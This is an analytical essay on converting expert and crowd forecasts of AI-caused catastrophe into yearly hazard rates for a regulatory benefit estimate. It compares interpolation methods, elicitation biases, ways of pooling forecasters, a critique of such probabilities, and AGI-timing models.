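*Probability of AI-Caused Disaster* combines two forecasts from the public forecasting site Metaculus into a 13.2% chance of an extreme disaster caused by AI this century. It also reports a separate Metaculus question on when the disaster would come, whose median had settled between 2035 and 2037. If the median is the end of 2036 and the count starts in 2027, half of the 13.2% falls within ten years, at a hazard of 0.68% a year, and the rate then drops to 0.11%. The risk over the 20-year window is 7.7%. A constant hazard fitted to the 13.2% alone would give 3.8%, so including the timing question doubles the result. Forecasters on the site thought 2027 to 2030 the most likely years, so even the flat rate up to 2036 places the risk later than they expected.

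### Questions with a distant date or none

The best-known survey figures on AI catastrophe are much harder to convert into annual hazard rates. Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in the fall of 2023 for the research group AI Impacts. In one question, they asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity, without specifying a date. The 1,321 researchers who answered it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

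The conversion formula needs a number of years, and this question does not supply one. If respondents were thinking of 2100, a constant hazard turns the 16.2% into a 4.7% risk for the window. If they were thinking of the next three centuries, the window risk is 1.2%. Read literally, the question covers all future time. A constant hazard over that period would make the catastrophe certain, so anyone who answers 16.2% must believe that the hazard eventually fades away, which contradicts the constant-hazard method.

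Another version of the question covered the next hundred years, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives its mean as 14.4%. Because this version has a fixed period, its mean can be converted to a constant hazard of 0.155% a year, counting from late 2023, and a window risk of 3.1%. Subtracting the 14.4% from the 16.2% would not give the risk after the hundredth year, because Grace and colleagues put variants of a question to different random groups of respondents. Both versions also cover disempowerment or extinction, not the death of a tenth of humanity, so neither can supply a missing date for the LEAP curve.

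Some surveys have the opposite problem of covering too few years. Saeri, Westerman and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks over the five years from 2025 to 2030. Such answers can inform estimates for the first four years of the window but not the other sixteen.

Grace and colleagues collected the data an analyst needs for the arrival of AI capabilities, but not for catastrophes. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each respondent's three points and averaged the curves.

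### Filling in the years between dates

A smooth curve is one of several ways to get from a few dates to a risk for every year. The flat steps used so far assume that the hazard rate is steady between dates. Straight lines assume that the cumulative probability grows by the same number of percentage points each year, which is the plain division of the previous section applied to one interval at a time. A Weibull curve, which engineers use for the lifetimes of parts, lets the hazard rise or fall smoothly. Its cumulative hazard after t years is:

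H(t) = (t ÷ b)^k

The hazard rises over time if k is above 1, falls if k is below 1 and stays constant if k is 1. Taking logarithms makes the formula linear, ln H = k × ln t − k × ln b, so an analyst can fit it in a spreadsheet by regressing ln H on ln t at the forecast dates. For the rapid-progress answers, at 4, 24 and 74 years, the fit gives k = 0.815 and b = 1,068 years.

| Rapid progress | Chance in 2027 | By 2030 | Chance in 2046 | By 2046 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
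|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat steps | 0.25% | 1% | 0.20% | 4.2% | 5% | 10% |
| Straight lines | 0.25% | 1% | 0.20% | 4.2% | 5% | 10% |
| Fitted Weibull curve | 0.34% | 1.05% | 0.15% | 3.8% | 4.4% | 10.7% |
| Constant hazard | 0.14% | 0.57% | 0.14% | 2.8% | 3.4% | 10% |

Flat steps and straight lines give nearly the same results here, as they do for any small forecast probability. The results differ more when the probabilities are larger. For the harm event, straight lines give 54% by the end of 2046, while flat steps give 55%. Both methods preserve the experts' forecasts, but they share a flaw. The yearly risk jumps at the start of 2031 and again at the start of 2051 only because the experts were asked about 2030 and 2050.

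The Weibull curve removes the jumps but doesn't match the experts' forecasts exactly, because it has only two parameters to fit three values. It puts the risk by 2050 at 4.4%, compared with the experts' 5%. Because k is below 1, its hazard rate is also highest at the start of 2027, and theoretically infinite at the first instant, although no forecaster said the risk would peak then.

The Weibull curve fits the slow-progress answers worse. Their implied hazard rises after 2030 and falls after 2050, but a Weibull hazard cannot do both. The fitted hazard (k = 1.13) rises all the way to 2100. The fit gives 0.7% by 2050 where the experts said 1%, and puts the window risk at 0.6% instead of 0.8%. A more flexible curve could pass through all three answers, but it would then have as many parameters as there are data points, and the analyst would again be choosing its shape between the dates. Flat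 steps are the better default for an agency because they reproduce every stated forecast and a reviewer can see exactly where the assumption lies.

A newer set of forecasts shows how much the hazard can vary within one flat step. In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute began publishing the median forecast of four leading AI models for a catastrophe in which AI is the proximate cause. On 10 September the median was 0.01% within twelve months, 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The last three figures alone imply a hazard of 0.12% a year to the end of 2030, 0.29% a year from then to 2050 and 0.14% a year from then to 2100, with a window risk of 4.9%. Adding the twelve-month forecast splits the first step into about 0.01% in the first year and an average of 0.14% a year from September 2027 to the end of 2030. A flat step would overstate the risk for most of 2027 about twelvefold,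 although splitting it barely changes the total for the window.

The four models' forecasts for 2050 range widely, from 1.5% to 7.5%. But models are more practical than a human panel for forecasting many dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) describes a system that runs every week and can cover many time horizons without tiring the forecaster. Its operators could ask about the end of every year from 2027 to 2046, and an agency using the answers would not need to interpolate.

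## Whether forecasts can be compared across dates and pooled across people

A hazard rate for the years between two dates comes from the difference between two forecasts, so a small error in either forecast can be a large error in the rate. Take the LEAP experts' unconditional medians of 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. Few people could explain why they said 0.3% and not 0.1% or 0.5%. Moving only that answer has these effects:

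| Answer for 2030 | Hazard per year, 2027–2030 | Hazard per year, 2031–2050 | Chance by end of 2046 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.025% | 0.096% | 1.6% |
| 0.3% | 0.075% | 0.086% | 1.7% |
| 0.5% | 0.125% | 0.076% | 1.7% |

The early hazard varies fivefold, enough to change whether the hazard rises or falls after 2030. The total risk over the window barely changes, because the 2050 forecast largely determines it. The present value of the example rule, which removes a tenth of the risk of a $10 trillion harm, ranges from $7.7 billion to $9.7 billion at a 7% discount rate, because risk in earlier years is discounted less. An agency can therefore trust the total for the window more than the figure for any one year, as long as the answers for 2030 and 2050 are consistent with each other. Experiments on how people judge time horizons give some reason to doubt that they are.

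### Neglect of the time horizon

In early 2012 the psychologist Barbara Mellers asked one random group of forecasters how likely the Assad regime in Syria was to fall within three months, and another group how likely it was to fall within six. Ordinary forecasters said 40% for three months and 41% for six. An analyst who read these as two points on one curve would conclude that the regime had a 40% chance of falling in the first three months and, if it survived them, a 1.7% chance of falling in the next three. At a steady hazard, a 40% chance over three months implies a 64% chance over six.

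Superforecasters gave 15% for the shorter period and 24% for the longer one, while a constant hazard would have implied 28% for the longer one. The Syrian question was an extreme case, and in Mellers's other tests ordinary forecasters did respond to the time horizon, though too little. *How generalizable is good judgment?* (Mellers, Baker and colleagues, 2017) lists sensitivity to the time horizon among the skills that superforecasters acquired for the task, so it may be possible to teach it to a panel.

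The AI Impacts survey shows a similar pattern. Grace and colleagues got a median of 5% both from the group that answered an undated question about extinction or disempowerment and from the group asked only about the next hundred years. Respondents may have thought that nearly all of the danger falls in this century, but the medians would also match if they had ignored the time limit.

Probability judgments also change when someone splits a period into parts. Redelmeier, Koehler, Liberman and Tversky (1995) described a heart attack patient to physicians and asked each for the probability of one of four outcomes: death during the hospital stay, death later but within a year, death between one and ten years, and survival beyond ten years. Exactly one of these must happen, so the probabilities should add up to 100%, but the physicians' average answers added up to 164%. People seem to find more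 reasons for an outcome once it is named. If an AI survey asked separately about the 2030s, the 2040s and each later decade, the answers would probably imply a higher total probability than one question about the whole period to 2100.

Grace and colleagues' results contain a hint of the same effect. A third group estimated the chance of extinction or disempowerment caused specifically by people's inability to control advanced AI. This is only one way AI advances could cause that outcome, so its probability should be no higher than for AI advances in general. The median was 10%, twice the figure for the broader question.

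Asking the same person about every date makes inconsistencies easier to notice but does not prevent them. In a survey of older people in India, *Eliciting Survival Expectations of the Elderly in Low-Income Countries* reports that about a quarter of respondents gave themselves a better chance of surviving a longer period than a shorter one. Such answers imply a negative hazard rate, which is impossible. A participant in the 2022 tournament recalled some forecasters making the same mistake, giving a higher probability for 2030 than for 2050. Errors are harder to notice when a respondent's answers change too little between dates, because the resulting curve looks plausible but puts too much of the risk at the start.

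### The format of the question

Grace and colleagues asked researchers when machines would outperform people at every task, and the date given a 50% chance was twice as far away when the question asked for probabilities as when it asked for years. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) gives the raw medians. Researchers asked for years put a 10% chance at 5 years away, a 50% chance at 20 and a 90% chance at 50. Those asked for probabilities gave 10% for 10 years, 30% for 20 and 50% for 40. Over the first twenty years, the answers given in years imply an average arrival rate of 3.5% a year, and those given as probabilities imply 1.8%. According to *High level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*, the gap between the 50% dates was about twenty years in each survey in the series.

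Wording has an even larger effect. Grace and colleagues' combined forecast put a 50% chance on machines outperforming people at every task by 2047, but the date for a 50% chance of automating every occupation was 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. Respondents may have read the questions differently, for instance by considering when employers would adopt the machines.

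Grace and colleagues do not know which format is more accurate and give the two equal weight. Some evidence favors asking for years. In *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024) had 1,147 people forecast quantities such as the dollar's exchange rate against the ruble over several surveys. People gave either values for fixed probabilities, which is equivalent to asking for years, or probabilities for fixed ranges of values. The correlation between a person's accuracy in the first survey and in the fifth was 0.58 with fixed probabilities and 0.26 with fixed ranges. Fixed probabilities therefore measure forecasting skill more consistently, though some respondents entered their values in the wrong order. The questions were answered within months, so the result may not apply to forecasts about 2050.

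By far the largest effect of format came from a public survey that accompanied the 2022 tournament. Ezra Karger, the Forecasting Research Institute's research director, described it in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Several hundred people recruited online gave a median 5% chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause, and 2% from AI. The researchers then showed the same people eight or ten known probabilities of rare events and asked again. The medians fell to 1 in 15 million for any cause and 1 in 30 million for AI.

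If the hazard is constant, the 2% forecast implies a 0.55% chance over the twenty-year window. With the example rule's figures, used only for scale, the expected benefit over that window is about $5.5 billion before discounting. If the forecast is 1 in 30 million instead of 2%, the expected benefit is about $9,000.

The second answers may not be better. When the researchers removed the rarest events from the list, several respondents simply chose the lowest remaining number, which suggests that they meant "very unlikely" rather than a specific figure. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, speaking personally, argued that the effect was probably smaller among the tournament's participants, since most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are more used to working with probabilities. That is plausible, but the institute had not yet run the experiment on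 either group when Karger gave the interview.

### One curve for each person

Published survey results usually give the median for each date. The median for 2030 and the median for 2050 can come from different people, so the curve through them may not describe anyone's view. Suppose three forecasters give these answers:

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Hazard per year, 2027–2030 | 2031–2050 | 2051–2100 |
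|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2% | 3% | 4% | 0.51% | 0.05% | 0.02% |
| Ben | 0.1% | 6% | 7% | 0.03% | 0.30% | 0.02% |
| Chloe | 0.5% | 1% | 20% | 0.13% | 0.03% | 0.43% |
| Median for each date | 0.5% | 3% | 7% | 0.13% | 0.13% | 0.08% |

Each forecaster expects one dangerous period and two much safer ones, but they disagree about which period is dangerous. Taking the median forecast for each date gives a hazard that is flat until 2050 and then falls slightly. An agency might read this as expert support for a constant hazard, although none of the three forecasts one. The medians also give a window risk of 2.5%, whereas building each person's curve first gives 2.8% for Ana, 4.8% for Ben and 0.9% for Chloe, with a median and a mean of 2.8%. The LEAP hazards in the previous section also come from medians for each date, so the individual forecasters' hazards may vary more sharply over time.

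An analyst also needs individual curves to combine answers in different formats, since there is no direct way to average a year with a probability. Grace and colleagues used gamma distributions, which have two parameters and so generally cannot pass through all three of a respondent's points. Adamczewski found that poor fits tended to match two points and miss the 10% or the 90% point. One respondent gave a 90% probability within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Curves that pass through every answer changed the combined arrival forecast very little, but they are still the safer choice for a regulatory window because a badly fitted early point falls within the years the agency is counting.

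How the analyst combines the curves matters much more. Adamczewski chose the median while expressing very low confidence that it was better than the mean, which earlier analyses had used. The median ignores how extreme the highest answers are, which is a serious defect for a benefit estimate because an expected benefit is an average. With the mean, unlike the median, an analyst gets the same number whether they calculate the rule's benefit under each forecaster's curve and average the results, or average the curves and calculate the benefit once.

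### Why disagreement makes the pooled hazard fall

Averaging the forecasters' survival probabilities has a consequence for the shape of the hazard curve. With w for each forecaster's weight and S for that forecaster's survival probability, the pooled survival probability is:

S_pooled(t) = sum of w × S(t)

Each forecaster's survival probability falls at a rate of λ(t) × S(t), so the pooled one falls at the sum of w × λ(t) × S(t). Dividing by the pooled survival probability gives the pooled hazard:

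λ_pooled(t) = sum of w × S(t) × λ(t) ÷ sum of w × S(t)

This is an average of the forecasters' hazard rates in which each weight is multiplied by the survival probability that the forecaster gave. Forecasters with high hazard rates expected survival to become unlikely, so their share of the weight shrinks as the years pass. Differentiating gives the slope of the pooled hazard:

slope of λ_pooled = average slope of the individual hazards − variance of the individual hazards

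Both terms use the current weights. If every forecaster holds a constant hazard, the first term is zero, and the pooled hazard must fall whenever the forecasters disagree, because the variance is then positive.

Take a panel in which half the members believe in a hazard of 2% a year and the other half in 0.02%:

| Date | Weight on the 2% view | Pooled hazard per year | Cumulative probability |
|---|---|---|---|
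| Start of 2027 | 50% | 1.01% | 0% |
| End of 2036 | 45% | 0.91% | 9.2% |
| End of 2046 | 40% | 0.82% | 16.7% |
| End of 2066 | 31% | 0.64% | 27.9% |
| End of 2100 | 19% | 0.39% | 39.4% |

If the panel had reported only its pooled forecast of 39.4% for 2100, the constant hazard rate would have been 0.68% a year and the window risk 12.6%, which is a quarter too low. Averaging the two hazard rates and holding the result constant at 1.01% a year gives a window risk of 18.3%, which is too high.

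The pooled hazard falls because each year without a catastrophe is evidence for the 0.02% view, even though nobody on the panel thinks that AI is becoming safer. The agency should use the falling curve when it issues the rule, because that curve shows what someone unsure between the two views should expect today.

How much this matters depends on how far apart the forecasters are in percentage points. In a follow-up to the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people, about half worried about AI and half skeptical. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the worried group put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 25%, and the skeptics put it at 0.1%. With equal weights and constant hazards, the pooled annual hazard falls only from 0.20% to 0.17%. The window risk is 3.8%, compared with 3.6% from an even conversion of the pooled figure.

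The same study shows why constant individual hazards may be a poor assumption. The skeptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group a 40% chance, to a set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years that included extinction and the loss of half the population. These events differ from those in the 2100 question, but the skeptics evidently expected much of the danger to come after 2100. If many forecasters expect rising hazards, the first term in the slope formula is positive and the pooled hazard may rise too.

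In *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate* (1998), Martin Weitzman applied the same mathematics to discounting. He argued that an analyst who does not know which constant discount rate is right should average the discount factors, e^(−rt), which take the place of survival probabilities. With equal weights on 3% and 7%, the effective rate starts at 5% and falls to 3.2% after 74 years, because the 7% discount factor becomes so small that it contributes little to the average. The 2003 circular gives uncertainty about the discount rate as a reason for using lower rates over long horizons, so an agency could cite it when explaining a falling pooled hazard.

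Christian Gollier showed that averaging future values instead of present values makes the effective discount rate rise with the time horizon, and economists argued at length about which average to use. Survival probabilities don't raise this problem, because the overall chance of surviving to a date is the average of the chances under each view, weighted by how likely each view is to be right.

Choosing those weights is harder. Of the 16.7% window risk in the example, 16.5 points come from the half of the panel that puts the risk at 2% a year, so the estimate depends heavily on how many such people the agency invites. Some statisticians prefer the geometric mean of the odds, which gives extreme answers, high or low, more influence and would put the window risk at 4.3%. As Adamczewski notes, this makes sense only if the extreme answers should be taken at face value, and a single answer of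 zero makes the whole average zero.

### The argument that the numbers are too unreliable

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject any use of these probabilities in policy. Their essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, is about extinction, but most of its argument also applies to the death of a tenth of humanity.

Narayanan and Kapoor start from the principle that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. On this principle, officials who act on a probability must be able to justify it to the public. Narayanan and Kapoor then argue that a forecaster has only three ways to convince a skeptic, and that each one fails for AI.

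A forecaster can reason from past cases, as car insurers do, but this requires a reference class, which is a set of events similar enough to the one in question. Extinction from AI has no reference class. Forecasters have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths, but none of these helps predict whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

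A forecaster can also deduce a probability from a theory. Astronomers do this for asteroids by combining counts of small impacts with the physics of large ones. The risk from AI depends on technological progress and governance, and nobody has a comparable model of either.

That leaves subjective judgment, and Narayanan and Kapoor point to the disagreement among forecasters in the 2022 tournament. A quarter of its AI experts put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38% and a quarter of superforecasters gave figures close to zero. The forecasters' written reasons contained few quantitative models.

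Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record is no reason to trust some forecasters over others on rare events. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of everything and another who gives the same forecasts but never goes below 1%. Telling the two apart with 95% confidence would take around a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and a trillion under another. The problem is especially serious for annual hazard rates, because every annual rate in the LEAP table is below 1%, where no realistic track record could reveal an overestimate.

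Finally, Narayanan and Kapoor expect the forecasts to be biased upward. People who think AI is extremely powerful are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Averaging cannot remove a bias that most forecasters share. Narayanan and Kapoor regard cost-benefit analysis as the most dangerous use of such numbers, because even a 1% chance of billions of deaths can justify drastic measures. They want governments to reject restrictions on AI development and adopt policies that help even if the risk is negligible.

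### Replies, and the forecasters' record

One reader replied under the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary, and that policies should also hold up if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor had placed the burden of proof on those who want to restrict freedom. That rule is defensible in political argument, but an agency cannot use it to fill in a benefit table. If it leaves the catastrophe out, it has in effect entered a zero, which is also a forecast and has no better evidence behind it.

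Karger argues that officials who debate AI policy already rely on unstated beliefs about the risk, and that published forecasts let others see and dispute such beliefs. Karger compares these forecasts with surveys of expected inflation, but the analogy is limited because inflation forecasters find out within a year or so whether they were right. Karger concedes that a policymaker will find it hard to rely on an unexplained number from strangers, and easier to rely on analysts who set out the mechanisms.

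Another reader objected that the risk has no natural baseline, since companies make AI systems controllable as part of making them useful, and nobody can say what the risk would be without that work. This is less of a problem for a regulatory analysis than for the general debate, because the agency's baseline is the world without its rule, including any safety work companies would do anyway.

The evidence on accuracy partly supports each side. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had known outcomes. Participants badly underestimated AI:

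| AI result that occurred | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

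These errors run in the opposite direction from the bias that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. But they concern capabilities, and someone can underestimate how fast AI improves while overestimating how dangerous it is. The errors are more likely to affect the timing of risk in the hazard curve. A forecaster who expected dangerous capabilities in the 2050s and now sees faster progress should move risk to earlier years. That shift raises the benefit of a rule with a twenty-year window, even if the total risk for the century stays the same.

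Surveys of AI researchers have erred in the same direction. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* notes that researchers in 2022 expected AI to first be able to write simple Python code around 2027, but that it could do so by 2024 at the latest. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the combined forecast for when machines would have a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task moved thirteen years earlier. A hazard curve based on the 2022 answers would have been out of date before an agency could finish a rulemaking.

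Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, so the results give little support to Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to prefer the superforecasters. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. The participants' median forecast was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's, which is some evidence that pooling helps, but the median did not beat the trend rule either.

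Short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-run risk. This is the most important result for an agency, because it means the agency cannot choose a catastrophe forecast by checking who was right about 2025. Argument has not settled the disagreement either, since few participants changed their minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that those who saw a high risk from AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how high others' long-run forecasts would be. In the follow-up study, the best short-term question Karger's team found was expected to close only about one percentage point of the 25-point gap by 2030.

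### What an agency could do instead

Some of the problems come from how surveys ask their questions, and an agency that commissions its own survey can avoid them. It could ask every forecaster about the same dates, in both formats, and then show each person the yearly hazards their answers imply. Forecasters who see that their answers imply 2030 is five times as dangerous as 2031 can decide whether they meant that. Nobody appears to have tested this check on AI catastrophe forecasts, but it takes little effort.

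The agency could also test whether its forecasters follow the rules of probability and give more weight to those who do. Mellers and colleagues cite several studies in which such weighting made pooled forecasts more than 30% more accurate than a simple average. Forecasters who follow these rules may still be wrong about AI, so the agency should also publish the unweighted result.

To meet the demand for justification, an agency could break the catastrophe into steps and have experts judge each one. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* covers fault trees, which trace the combinations of failures that lead to a disaster, and structured elicitation, in which experts follow a set procedure for giving their judgments. A fault tree lets a reviewer challenge individual steps, which a bare estimate of 5% does not. But naming more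 routes to disaster may inflate the total, as the physicians' 164% suggests.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects, where forecasters can build a track record. An agency could use those forecasts to estimate the timing of the hazard, and explicitly state the danger once the milestone arrives as a separate, subjective assumption. Or it could avoid choosing a probability and calculate how large the risk would have to be for the rule's benefits to equal its costs.

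An agency that uses the forecasts should report the rule's benefit under each forecaster's curve as well as the average. For the panel split between 2% and 0.02% a year, the undiscounted benefit of the example rule is about $330 billion under the higher forecast and $4 billion under the lower. The average of $167 billion is the right expected value if both views deserve equal weight, but a decision-maker who saw only the average would not know that it matches neither forecast.

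## Hazard that depends on when advanced AI arrives

A model that bases the timing of the hazard on forecasts of AI milestones combines a probability distribution over the date when some capability arrives with a hazard that starts or jumps on that date.

With dates counted in years from the start of 2027, the chance of catastrophe by date t is:

P(t) = ∫ f(a) × G(t − a) da, with a running from 0 to t

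The arrival date is a, and f(a) da is the chance that the capability arrives in a short interval da around that date. The integral of f over all dates is the chance that the capability ever arrives, which can be below 1. G(t − a) is the chance that a catastrophe happens within t − a years of arrival. Multiplying f(a) da by G(t − a) gives the chance that the capability arrives around date a and a catastrophe follows by date t, and the integral adds up these chances for all arrival dates up to t. In a spreadsheet, an analyst can replace the integral with a sum over rows, one for each arrival year.

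Weaker AI may also be dangerous. If it adds a constant hazard λ₀ throughout, the formula becomes P(t) = 1 − e^(−λ₀t) × (1 − ∫ f(a) × G(t − a) da). The examples below set λ₀ to zero, so the hazard starts when advanced AI arrives.

### When forecasters expect AGI

The usual milestone is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which has no agreed definition. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines it for LEAP's eighth survey wave (20 April to 11 May 2026) as a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labor.

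The median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100. Assuming it arrives by then, the experts' median forecasts were a 25% chance of arrival by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters gave the same 80% chance and a median date of 2047.

The survey question was whether more than half of LEAP's panelists will agree that AGI exists, and that agreement could come well after the danger starts. A company could use such a system internally before selling it. A system could also help someone kill a tenth of humanity without being able to do an accountant's job. Both possibilities are reasons to start the hazard somewhat earlier than the survey's dates.

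Forecasters who work on AI safety expect AGI much sooner. The February 2026 *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* covers 59 people who attended a conference on existential risk. Their median date for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033, although the survey's definition required AI that could do over 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, including physical ones. The organizers had invited people already worried about AI, and people who think AGI is distant are less likely to work on AI safety. Metaculus's median was February 2033 in early September 2026, according to a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's blog.

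The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, has some of the earliest dates. Its authors forecast several milestones on the way to AGI. The earliest is the Automated Coder, which the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines as the point at which an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for that work. The August forecasts come from Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*:

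| Forecaster, 2026 | Milestone | Early date | Median | Late date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, May | AGI, if before 2100 | 2039 (25%) | 2050 | 2065 (75%) |
| Safety leaders, February | AGI, with physical jobs | 2030 (25%) | 2033 | not asked |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, August | Automated Coder | January 2027 (10%) | November 2027 | April 2030 (90%) |
| Brendan Halstead, August | Automated Coder | January 2027 (10%) | January 2029 | January 2050 (90%) |
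| Eli Lifland, August | Automated Coder | June 2027 (10%) | January 2030 | October 2070 (90%) |

By November, the people who had set these dates already thought they looked late. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected a more advanced milestone, an AI researcher good enough to replace a company's whole human research staff, to arrive in 2027. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, a stricter standard than LEAP's AGI, would exist before 2028. Spreading LEAP's first quartile evenly over 2027 to 2039 gives only a 1.5% chance of AGI in 2027.

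An agency needs to adjust the AI Futures Project's forecasts before using them in a baseline. Since August, the project has assumed that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. The baseline should include any slowdown that would happen without the rule, such as one caused by foreign restrictions or a voluntary pause, so its arrival dates should be somewhat later than the project's.

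I still expect LEAP's dates to prove too late. In the same survey, the median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 the best AI would have an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. METR, which tests AI models, measured 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey had closed. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) found that almost everyone expected slower progress than occurred over the 18 months to October 2026, with superforecasters among those furthest off.

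Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* lists reasons advanced AI could arrive later, including a shortage of computing power around 2028 and the possibility that AI improves more slowly near the top of the human range, where there is less training data. Its main reason for dates after 2045 is a residual chance of being wrong about everything. A distribution for a rule analysis should keep some probability after 2045, because any risk that follows an arrival that late falls outside the window.

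### The same 10% with two arrival dates

Suppose the total risk is 10% by the end of 2100 and the danger after AGI arrives is spread evenly over ten years. If the analyst treats each LEAP date as the end of that year and spreads arrivals evenly between the dates, AGI has a 25% chance of arriving in each of four periods: 2027 to 2039, 2040 to 2050, 2051 to 2065, and 2066 to 2099. These probabilities assume that AGI arrives before 2100.

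The share of the ten dangerous years that has passed by the end of 2046 depends on when AGI arrives. It is 100% for arrival by the end of 2036, 50% for arrival at the end of 2041, and 0% for arrival after 2046. Weighted by the probability of each arrival date, the average is 29.7%. The same calculation for the end of 2100 gives 97.0%, because if AGI arrives in the 2090s, some of the dangerous years fall after 2100. The window therefore contains 29.7 ÷ 97.0, or 30.6%, of the century's risk, which makes the window risk 3.1%.

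The 80% chance of arrival cancels out of that share, but it affects how dangerous AGI must be for the total to reach 10%. The chance of catastrophe within ten years of arrival would have to be 0.10 ÷ (0.80 × 0.970), or 12.9%. An agency should publish this figure because reviewers can debate it more easily than a total for the century.

The total risk of 3.1% is close to the 2.8% from a constant hazard, but only about a third of it falls in the first ten years of the window, rather than half. The annual chance of catastrophe rises from 0.01% in 2027 to 0.19% in 2036 and 0.22% in 2046.

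If AGI instead arrives at the end of 2030, the dangerous years run from 2031 to 2040, and the whole 10% risk falls in the window. With a 90% chance of arrival around 2030 and a 10% chance in the 2050s, the risk in the window is 9%. Moving the arrival date therefore triples the estimated risk in the window, even though the assumed risk over the century stays the same.

A median near 2030 does not establish this result by itself. Lifland's August median for the Automated Coder was January 2030, but his 90% date was October 2070. If the ten dangerous years began with that milestone, the forecast would imply only that at least half of the century's risk fell in the window. How much more than half would depend on how the probability is spread between 2030 and 2070, so an agency should ask forecasters for more than a median.

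The formula also assumes that AGI is equally dangerous whenever it arrives, which forecasters probably don't believe. In LEAP's ninth wave, the forecast risk was about five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress. The *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* also reports that people who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risks, though the correlation was weak (r = −0.25). If AGI that arrives by 2050 is twice as dangerous as AGI that arrives later, the window risk under the LEAP dates rises from 3.1% to 4.0%. To allow for this, the analyst replaces G(t − a) with a function of both the arrival date and the time since arrival.

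### How long the danger lasts

The ten-year period was an arbitrary choice. The table compares it with a shorter transition, a hazard that falls gradually as protections improve, and a hazard that stays at its raised level for good. The total is 10% by 2100 in every row:

| Hazard after arrival | Chance by end of 2046, LEAP dates | Same, arrival at end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk spread evenly over two years | 3.9% | 10% |
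| Risk spread evenly over ten years | 3.1% | 10% |
| Hazard halves every ten years | 2.1% | 6.9% |
| Hazard permanently raised | 0.9% | 2.4% |

In the last row, a permanently raised hazard puts less risk in the window than the 2.8% from an even spread starting in 2027, even with AGI in 2030. That scenario has no risk before arrival and spreads it over the seventy years afterwards, most of which fall outside the window. Early arrival front-loads the hazard only if the danger later subsides. An agency that cites early AGI forecasts as a reason for urgency also has to explain why it expects the danger to be concentrated soon after arrival.

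LEAP's own answers offer a rough test. If the analyst fixes only the ninth wave's unconditional 5% for 2100 and uses the AGI dates from the eighth wave, the model gives forecasts for 2030 and 2050:

| Hazard after arrival | By 2030 | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk spread evenly over two years | 0.3% | 2.4% |
| Risk spread evenly over ten years | 0.08% | 2.0% |
| Hazard halves every ten years | 0.06% | 1.4% |
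| Hazard permanently raised | 0.02% | 0.6% |
| LEAP experts' answers | 0.3% | 2% |

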